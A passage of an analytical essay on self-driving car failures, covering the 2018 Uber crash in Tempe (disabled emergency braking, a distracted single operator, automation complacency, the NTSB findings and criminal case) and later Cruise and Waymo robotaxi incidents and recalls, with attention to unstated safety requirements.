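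Volvo and Uber gave investigators two reasons for disabling Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems told it to brake. Both are real engineering problems, but only the radar problem applied to the collision warning, because the warning sends no command to the brakes.

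In Volvo's simulation of the crash, City Safety detected Herzberg as a hazard 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even when the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations of her movement, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The result is probably optimistic. Besides ideal sensors, the simulation assumed a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety was also near its stated limits. According to the NTSB, it could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and Uber's car was going slightly faster than that until about a second before impact. It could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, or 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing from 43 mph to below 10 requires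 a larger reduction than either, although the car's slowdown for the turn may account for some of the difference.

Tests with real cars give some support to the view that Volvo's emergency braking system could have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and it avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds of up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

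Its criticism of Uber did not depend on whether City Safety would have worked that night. Uber had replaced City Safety, which could brake hard to soften a collision, with an ADS that could not. In some respects, the ADS was also worse at avoiding collisions.

### Correcting the three decisions

Uber changed all three before it returned to public roads in December 2018. It first shortened action suppression to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed it. A similar test before the crash could have shown whether the full second was necessary.

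The ADS could now brake in an emergency even if braking would only make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The NTSB mentions no change to the braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. With no wait before braking, the car in the earlier example hits at about 23 mph under the new jerk limit, compared with 35 mph under the old one.

Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while the ADS was driving. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies worked out which system should take priority in different circumstances when both commanded braking. Within nine months of the test fleet coming off the road, these changes had resolved the problems that had kept City Safety off.

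Uber's low-speed tests after these changes produced no extra false alarms, but they do not show whether the ADS could have managed without the wait at the speed it was allowed to drive in Tempe. A car needs over three times as much distance to stop from 45 mph as from 25 mph, so at the higher speed its software has to judge hazards from much further away, where the sensors provide less detail and mistakes are more likely.

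## Reliance on a single human operator

Uber relied on the operator to handle whatever the ADS could not, including emergencies that called for hard braking. While the ADS was driving, Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake pedal, take control in an emergency, and report unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. She could take control at once by steering, braking or accelerating.

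The NTSB found that Uber assumed an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take over in time. This required the operator to stay alert through long uneventful periods, notice a failure without warning and respond within a few seconds. Uber's procedures set no standard for how well the operator had to do any of this. The closed-course training with dummy pedestrians could not show whether operators would manage it, because trainees knew to expect obstacles. The investigators describe no test of how quickly an operator reacted after an hour of uneventful driving, although Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break.

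Uber explicitly required its operators to watch the road, and the operator in the Tempe crash failed to do so. The company assumed that its operators could and would keep watching, and seldom checked whether they did, although it had the means.

### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's gaze. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of North Mill Avenue where the crash happened one lap later. A car travelling at the 45 mph limit covers a third of a mile in that time. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Tempe police found a similar rate, counting more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's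 *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018).

The crash timeline shows that the operator's last look down took up nearly all of the final six seconds, and that she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. Streaming service records show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58.

Her explanation changed over time. She told NTSB investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data show she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The camera recorded her placing a phone at the bottom of the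 console before the drive. Investigators identified it as her personal phone, but it was out of the camera's view during the trip. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it.

The operator was not watching the road, whichever phone she was looking at. But if she was reading work messages, some of the distraction came from the way Uber ran its tests.

### From two operators to one

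When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. Green's *Death By Uber 1*, part of a human factors study of the crash, says that the person in the driver's seat also called out obstacles such as bicycles, and the tagger confirmed on the laptop that the automated driving system had detected them. If that was the usual practice, the pair could learn that the software had missed something before the miss caused an emergency.

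Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told investigators that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that some employees had safety concerns about the change. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified the work, but concluded that the remaining operator had more to do than before, because she now had to look away from the road to use it. She also no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or remind her of her duties. The reminder would probably have mattered most in this case, because few people would stream television for 40 minutes beside a colleague who could report them.

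Within weeks of Uber cutting the number of people in the car from two to one, its engineers decided to turn off hard braking, which meant the remaining operator had to intervene in more situations. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone considered the two decisions together.

Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed executives about safety, warning that cars were "routinely in accidents" (Corbett 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He proposed shrinking the fleet, putting more than one backup driver in each car, and letting junior employees halt testing (The Drive, *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*). Green writes that at least one Uber supervisor, perhaps Miller, asked for the second person back after noticing that cars with one occupant often returned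 damaged. No published figures compare damage to cars with one and two occupants, so this observation is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that removing the second person caused the damage.

The inward-facing camera could have made up for some of the loss, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the recordings. Uber could not document how often it made spot checks, and said the checks usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings showed 18 operators breaking the company's rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy prescribed dismissal for using a phone while operating a car.

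Uber knew that operators used their phones. Its checks depended largely on somebody reporting a problem, but it had removed the second operator from the car, who was best placed to report the first. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

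### No warning when the ADS could not classify an object

The ADS sounded an alert when it was about to leave the mapped area or detected a fault in its equipment. Nothing in the record suggests that Uber required an alert when the software repeatedly changed its classification of an object in the road. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so the operator had no obvious way to tell that the ADS kept reclassifying Herzberg.

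About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That was not an emergency, but her response time gives a rough idea of what a warning might have achieved. If the ADS had sounded an alert 4.2 seconds before impact, when it reclassified Herzberg from "other" to "vehicle", and the operator had again taken three seconds to respond, she would have braked 1.2 seconds before impact. By the earlier estimate for full braking from that moment, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39.

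An alert at the start of action suppression would have helped much less, because it would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 0.2 seconds before the operator looked up anyway.

Alerting the operator at every change of class would probably have been useless, because a developing classifier may change its mind about many harmless objects on a city street. A more practical requirement would be:

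> If the ADS cannot settle on a class for an object in the road ahead, it must alert the operator early enough for someone who is looking elsewhere to stop the car.

Engineers could have estimated the number of false alerts from recorded drives before choosing how long an object must remain doubtful.

The existing alerts may even have encouraged the operator to look away, because someone who hears a sound whenever the ADS disengages can come to expect one whenever it fails. Green argues further that the operator had reason to expect a timely request to take over, since such requests are a basic feature of level 3 automation. This argument is weaker, because a person using level 3 automation may stop watching until the car signals them to take over, but Uber told its operators to watch continuously while the ADS was still under development.

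### Experiments on supervising automation

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a machine that usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial work. The NTSB cites evidence that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so improving an automated system can make its supervisor less reliable.

Green's *Death By Uber 3* describes several driving-simulator experiments. In one, a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson, some participants drove and others supervised a highly automated car, in sessions of about 40 minutes. In one test, another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the participants' lane. The drivers responded after about 0.9 seconds and the supervisors after about 2.4.

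A 2020 experiment by Fu and colleagues is closer to the Tempe crash. Participants supervised a simulated car that had to predict whether pedestrians beside the road would cross in front of it. In one set of trials, the car missed some of the people who crossed, and the supervisors stayed vigilant, braked quickly and avoided collisions. In another set, the car detected everyone until the last trial, when it failed and most of the cars hit the pedestrian. Green gives no numbers, but the pattern fits the theory of complacency.

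This makes progress in testing hard to judge. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of a car. The ADS misses 20, but the operator has learned to expect mistakes and catches 19 of them, so the car hits one person. After an upgrade, the ADS misses only two, but the operator has relaxed and catches only one, so the car still hits one person.

In a simulator study by Missy Cummings, drivers on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after 20 minutes on average, and some after eight. The Tempe operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the crash happened. At that evening's pace, her 73 laps of the loop add up to nearly 30 hours on the same roads, far longer than the simulator study.

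However, these experiments do not fully explain her behaviour, because they mostly measure how well people perform when they are trying to watch. The show began playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that trip cannot have led her to start it, but trust built up on earlier trips could have. Green cites a 2017 study by Large and colleagues in which supervisors spent more time on other tasks as they came to trust the automation. The 18 operators whom Uber caught using phones also suggest that the job encouraged such behaviour, though nobody can say how common it was without knowing how many operators Uber checked.

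It is also unclear how reliable the car seemed to its operator. Green describes a highly reliable system that lulled her, but also cites reports that cars often came back damaged. Both could be true if the ADS drove this familiar loop well and had more trouble elsewhere. The NTSB counted her laps but did not report how often she had to intervene.

### Whether an attentive operator would have stopped in time

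According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. When the radar first detected her, the car was finishing a curve, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg had entered the left through lane. The investigators calculated that a driver could have stopped in time from there by braking fully within 1.9 seconds.

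That limit is probably too strict. The calculation appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time remaining before impact. But a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would at full speed, so the driver had more time than the calculation gives. Like the earlier braking example, the table is based on a steady speed of 44 mph, a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and then braking at 9 metres per second squared.

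| Driver brakes after reaching the straight | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | Drivers in the 2009 experiment | Stops about 32 m short |
| 1.9 s | The investigators' limit | Stops about 12 m short |
| 2.4 s | Supervisors in the 2009 experiment | Stops about 2 m short |
| 3.0 s | A slower supervisor | Hits at about 30 mph |

On these figures, an ordinary driver who noticed Herzberg promptly would have stopped easily. For someone supervising an automated car, the margin is too small to tell whether they would have stopped in time. The response times come from a simulated encounter with a vehicle, and drivers may take longer to notice a person in dark clothes at night.

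The evidence on visibility is mixed. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood at the roadside with a bicycle, in clothing similar to Herzberg's. The officer could see her from 637 feet away. But the car was moving at 5 mph and the officer knew to expect someone, so the test shows that Herzberg could be seen but doesn't establish when an unprepared driver would have noticed her. Green argues that the police measured both sight distance and reaction time incorrectly. He believes that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit her, because she was dark against a dark road, approached from the side and was crossing where drivers do not expect anyone. Griffiths and Van Staveren (2023) add that drivers typically brake hard and swerve only when a collision is obviously imminent.

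Unlike a driver, a supervisor also has to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself. At this speed, the ADS could wait until about two seconds before impact to begin ordinary braking and still stop in time. An operator who waited to see whether it would do so had only about 0.6 seconds left to start braking and still stop short of Herzberg. Uber made this harder by expecting operators to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent, and not merely because the software had misclassified something.

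The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This is easier to defend than the police's conclusion that the crash would not have happened if the operator had been watching, which is more certain than the evidence allows. Green goes too far in the other direction when he concludes that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". He writes elsewhere that the odds of avoiding the collision would have been higher if the operator had been looking ahead. Even braking too late to stop would have reduced the force of the impact, and it might have let Herzberg get clear, since Griffiths and Van Staveren estimate that she needed less than another metre.

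### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors at Uber were inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against complacency. The NTSB attributed these to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

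Green accepts most of this analysis but thinks it contradicts the probable cause finding. He argues that if people predictably stop paying attention in such a job, the job itself is the cause, and that Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than the operator did. He suspects that investigators tend to name the last human action as the cause, and cites a review in which a human was the cause in 26 of 27 NTSB cases. Such a rule would be inconsistent here, because the software also failed in the last seconds and Herzberg was walking into the car's path. He also considers her behaviour a major cause.

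His criticism of the label is persuasive. A reader who sees only the probable cause will think that the crash was mainly one person's fault, although the NTSB states that it does not assign blame. In practice, the two sides are closer than they seem, because all six of the report's recommendations are about how testing is managed or authorised, and none is about disciplining operators. The recommendations are addressed to Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state motor vehicle agencies.

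Green also argues that automation complacency is a circular explanation because the only evidence for this mental state is the inattention it is supposed to explain. That would be true if investigators inferred complacency from this crash alone. But in their experiment, Fu and colleagues varied how often the automation failed and measured how supervisors responded, so the idea's predictions can be tested.

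The operator's inattention was predictable, but it was also partly her choice. She knew that Uber banned phones, and nothing about the task forced her to start a television show. Uber could expect some operators to do this and needed a test programme that stayed safe when they did. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed complacency to both the operator and Uber. He thought Uber had dropped the second operator partly because the tests were going so well.

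### Safety culture or software requirements

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on self-driving car safety, argues on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that the main lesson is about safety culture rather than the software or the distracted operator. A company needs a culture strong enough to put an alert operator in the car on every trip. Companies test prototypes on the road to find defects, so defects are to be expected, and any claim that this car was safe to test depended on a person who could step in. Operators predictably lose focus, so firing one does not protect the next pedestrian.

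He also rejects the defence that some deaths must be accepted for the sake of progress. He estimates that ordinary American cars travel about 500 million miles for each pedestrian they kill. Uber's 50,000 trips round the Tempe loop covered about 560,000 miles, roughly 1/900 of that distance. One death is too few to give a reliable rate, but a test fleet of this size would probably kill no one if it matched ordinary cars.

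If Koopman is right, the missing crossing goal and the discarded track history explain why the ADS failed, but not why its failure was allowed to kill someone. The most important unstated requirement would then concern the test programme:

> Before testing on public roads, a company must show that its operators will notice a failure and stop the car in time, even after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

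Uber had instructions for its operators but no adequate evidence that operators could follow them. Koopman's argument therefore weakens the idea that software requirements were the whole problem, though there may also have been an unstated requirement at a higher level.

Software and supervision cannot be sharply separated in this case. Uber's engineers chose the emergency braking rules, which were not defects for a test driver to discover, and those rules determined how much the operator had to do and how quickly. Nobody can judge whether an operator is good enough without knowing which situations the software will leave to her and whether it will warn her.

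Koopman dismisses better braking as the main lesson because it would not "entirely prevent" another death, but neither would safety culture. If the job can be expected to make operators complacent, a careful company will want automatic braking as well as an alert operator, since each can catch some of the other's failures. The NTSB took this view and criticised Uber for removing several layers of protection at once.

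Koopman's argument also applies only to testing with a person on board. A company that removes the operator loses the protection that made software defects tolerable.

### Two operators again

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary, while the other handled the tablet and served as a second lookout. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. Pennsylvania recommended a second operator or enhanced training only above 25 mph, so Uber's precautions at that speed exceeded the state's guidance.

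A new camera system monitored the driver's gaze during the trip. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The exact threshold would have mattered in Tempe, but the NTSB does not give it. A chime after three seconds would have sounded about three seconds before impact. The Tempe operator began to steer about one second after she looked up, so she might have had time to stop. A chime after five seconds would have sounded when she was already looking up.

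The larger benefit would probably have come earlier. With a three-second threshold, the system would have reacted to several glances in the last three minutes alone, and a supervisor would have received a report of the 26.5-second look more than 20 minutes before the crash.

A gaze monitor can show only that a person's eyes are on the road. In an experiment at MIT, people needed 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a hazard after a single glance at the road, but they knew they were looking for one. An operator who has watched a car drive itself for hours may look straight ahead and still respond late. The NTSB said the second operator and the camera only began to address Uber's lack of oversight.

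### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which according to Scripps News carried a minimum of one year in prison. They did not charge Uber. On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) placed her on supervised probation for three years from that date. It left the offence undesignated, so the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

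At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, NHPR reported. This was her main job, but Uber had also given her the tagging, which sometimes required her to look away. Her lawyer, who asked for six months of unsupervised probation, argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Unlike negligent homicide, endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so the plea does not settle whether she could have stopped in time if she had been watching. Because there was no trial, no jury decided which phone she was looking at or how visible Herzberg was. Defendants also sometimes accept a lesser charge to avoid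 the risk of prison.

The case is also weak evidence of Uber's share of the responsibility. Prosecutors may decline to charge a company because they doubt they can prove a crime, and a company can run a dangerous test programme without committing one.

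## Later robotaxi failures at Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo later ran robotaxis with no operator on board to correct the software. When a car met something it could not handle, it could ask a remote worker for advice or act on its own. Uber had relied on its operator to meet several needs, so these driverless cars are a good test of whether companies had since designed their software to meet such needs.

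### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light changed, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a pedestrian stepped into it against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

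Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timelines with those in a law firm's report on how Cruise dealt with regulators. Cruise paid for both reports and redacted much of Exponent's. Koopman recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible.

| Time from impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Pedestrian | ADS |
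|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s before | 5.5 | Enters the crosswalk | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane; keeps accelerating |
| 5.3 s before | 13.5 | Leaves the Cruise car's lane | Keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 s before | – | About to stop in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but does not consider a collision |
| 2.9 s before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her | Holds its speed for about a second |
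| 2.0 s before | – | Not yet clear of the Nissan | Loses track of her; detects her only intermittently from here |
| 0.78 s before | 18.4 | Enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| 0.25 s before | 19.1 | In the car's path | Commands steering and braking because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 s | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s after | – | The left front wheel runs over her | – |
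| 1.78 s after | 0 | Under the car | Stops |
| 1.83 s after | Rises to 7.7 | Under the car | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s after | – | Under the car | Responds to a slipping wheel by slowing to a stop |
| 8.8 s after | 0 | Under the car | Comes to rest |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, Cruise's ADS did much better than Uber's had. It tracked her for more than half a minute, recognised her as a pedestrian and predicted that she would cross. But it also predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so it more than doubled the car's speed while she was in its lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's vehicle code, under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must take due care and slow down or do whatever else her safety requires. A lawyer could dispute this because the code allows alternatives to slowing down, but the extra speed still left less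 time to react to anything unexpected.

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck her. But Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. She was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds before the impact, and attentive drivers in the 2009 simulator experiment took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a hazard. "Unavoidably" may therefore be fair for a human driver who waited until she was in the lane to react, but not for a computer. Exponent also accepted that some drivers would have braked earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit somebody a few feet away.

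The unstated requirement here was that the car treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to its own lane. Cruise's staff said it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". This suggests that nobody had considered the need. Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

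### The condition missing from Cruise's rule

Cruise did have a rule for what its cars should do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's collision detection subsystem chose a response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Pulling over was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though Koopman points out that the risk in that condition need not be minimal.

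The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian because she was so close to the front. The ADS registered a side impact and pulled over. A map error contributed to this decision, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over would therefore have achieved little even if nobody had been under the car.

The rule needed a condition:

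> After any collision, do not move while a person may be under the car.

Drivers do not need to be told to find out what happened after an impact before driving on. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human would have known there had been an impact and would not have continued without finding out more.

The rule sometimes kept the car stationary, so somebody at Cruise had evidently considered that moving could be wrong. Most likely, the engineers relied on the software's classification of the impact to identify those cases, which would make this a need that people assumed something else would meet. But if Cruise had a written requirement for the car to stay put after running somebody over, the software failed to meet a stated requirement. The public documents do not include the specification, so it is unclear whether such a requirement existed, and the same uncertainty applies to most of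 Uber's decisions.

The Cruise car's safety depended on a correct label, as the Uber car's had. Cruise's ADS assigned the collision the wrong type and so chose the wrong manoeuvre. Both systems also treated missing information as a sign of safety. Uber's ADS presumed that an object it could not identify was stationary, and Cruise's ADS stopped planning around a pedestrian it had lost track of. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car, just as investigators had found none in Uber's that would explain the crash.

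The missing condition needs the word "may" because the ADS had not established that the pedestrian was under the car. It had, however, lost track of her two seconds before hitting something, and it had braked on the presumption that whatever it hit could be a vulnerable road user. The left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. Requiring the car to rule out a trapped person would have kept it from moving, but requiring proof of one would not. Koopman proposes the stricter version, in which the car must locate every vulnerable road user, including any underneath it, before it moves.

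A car that waits in the road blocks traffic, and San Francisco had often criticised Cruise for stranded cars. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design, but he offers no direct evidence. The wait need not have been long in this case. Remote workers in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over, after standing still for about a twentieth of a second. Waiting would have been the safe choice here, unlike in Tempe, where Uber's ADS paused for a second when it needed to brake.

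The absence of an operator mattered most during the dragging. Koopman argues that a supervisor in the car could have prevented it, and the timing supports him. A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to respond to the impact, like those in the 2009 experiment, would have braked about half a second after the car moved off and more than six seconds before it finally came to rest. Even a supervisor distracted by a television show would probably have noticed the car hit a person.

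### How rare is rare enough?

Cruise kept its driverless fleet running for more than three weeks after the crash. Its chief executive called the event extremely rare, according to Koopman. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had met with the state's regulator the day after the crash and had not said that the car dragged the pedestrian. Two days later, Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and paused the whole fleet. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that a car with the new version would have stayed still.

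A collision that rare would hardly ever happen to one driver, but it would happen fairly regularly in a large fleet. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a fleet with Cruise's software would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

The recall covered only what the car did after a collision. NHTSA's investigation, which began two weeks after the crash, was broader and asked whether Cruise's cars were using "appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway". It did not specify how much caution was appropriate. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five involved a collision and three involved an injury. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA then closed the case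 because of the recall and because Cruise had stopped operating. It did not decide whether a car should speed up towards somebody in a crosswalk.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. The requirement is public and easy to check, and many buses carry cameras that record violations. The need for Waymo's cars to stop was therefore written down, whereas one might say that the need in Uber's case never was.

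Waymo's cars broke this kind of rule repeatedly in the autumn of 2025. On 22 September in Atlanta, a car with no operator came out of a side street towards a bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the students, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a conflict between two rules. Waymo had designed its cars to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, but also not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. The rules did not cause this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the ADS sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the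 road.

A rule meant to help school buses therefore made the cars pass them illegally. The system failed to meet a stated requirement, but the gap in the software resembled the one at Cruise, because a sensible rule lacked an exception. A person who had learned both rules would not think that a bus with its stop arm out was waiting for her to move. The conflict between the rules did no apparent harm until engineers changed something else.

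Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December, after its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It reported no collisions and argued that its cars could still detect people while passing a bus. This is only partly reassuring, because a bus can hide a child from the sensors until she steps out, and a moving car may then be unable to stop in time.

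The Austin Independent School District's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 violations by 20 November. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so these five do not prove that it failed. Waymo's own filing lists only the 12 citations that the company had linked to the conflict between the two rules, and some of the others may have had a different cause.

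### A wrong answer from Michigan

A later incident in Austin involved a different factor, a remote worker's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the correction, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes these events but gives no probable cause, because the investigation is still open.

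Of all the failures at Waymo, this one is the most like Tempe. The system handed a decision to a human, and nothing prevented the human's mistake from reaching the road. The jobs were different, however. Uber's operator had to notice danger without being prompted, and Waymo's remote worker had to answer one question about a scene hundreds of miles away. The car had also done the right thing before it asked. A possible requirement would be:

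> If a remote worker's answer conflicts with what the car's sensors detect at a stopped school bus, the car must stay where it is until somebody resolves the conflict.

This could hold up traffic behind a broken-down bus, but a short wait matters little compared with the risk to a child. Nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for the criteria by which the ADS or a remote worker could decide to pass a stopped school bus.

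Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, five of them driven by humans. The law does not excuse a self-driving car for doing what human drivers around it do, although a company could argue that its cars are no worse than the surrounding traffic. Engineers cannot guarantee that a system will never fail, so they still need a target for how rarely it may fail, which the law does not provide.

### Did the correction work?

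On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing that remedy, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

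The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the correction was probably much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next eight months of school. Then 60% would have come after the correction, although the monthly rate had fallen from ten to fewer than four. Waymo's fleet was also growing, which would tend to raise the later count. NHTSA may well find that the correction resolved the conflict between the two rules and that the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote workers.

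Still, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the company had declared the problem corrected. The law, the school district and Waymo's own engineers had all stated the requirement, but the cars did not reliably meet it. Bus cameras and citations revealed these failures, and no injuries were reported, whereas the failure at Tempe came to light through a death.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. Cars that run the same software can all misread a closure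 in the same way within hours.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, joined by "and/or": the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The Phoenix cases fit the description of a stated requirement that the system did not meet, because the signs were there and the cars did not recognise them. The Bay Area cases are harder to classify. If a car recognised the cones and drove between them to avoid some other hazard, its rule for avoiding hazards did not adequately limit where the car could go. Waymo does not report how many of the seven cars did this.

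On balance, the recall as a whole is best described as a failure to meet a stated requirement. Lane closures apply to everyone, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) takes the closure as given and treats the software as the defect. This differs considerably from Tempe, because Uber's prediction software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing where Herzberg did, whereas Waymo's cars were supposed to respond to closures and failed to. An operator could have steered Waymo's cars away from the cones in either city, but none was present.

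Waymo's remedy improved recognition and gave construction zones a higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it may be in a construction zone. Cruise's car had needed a similar rule after its collision, one that takes effect before the software is certain.

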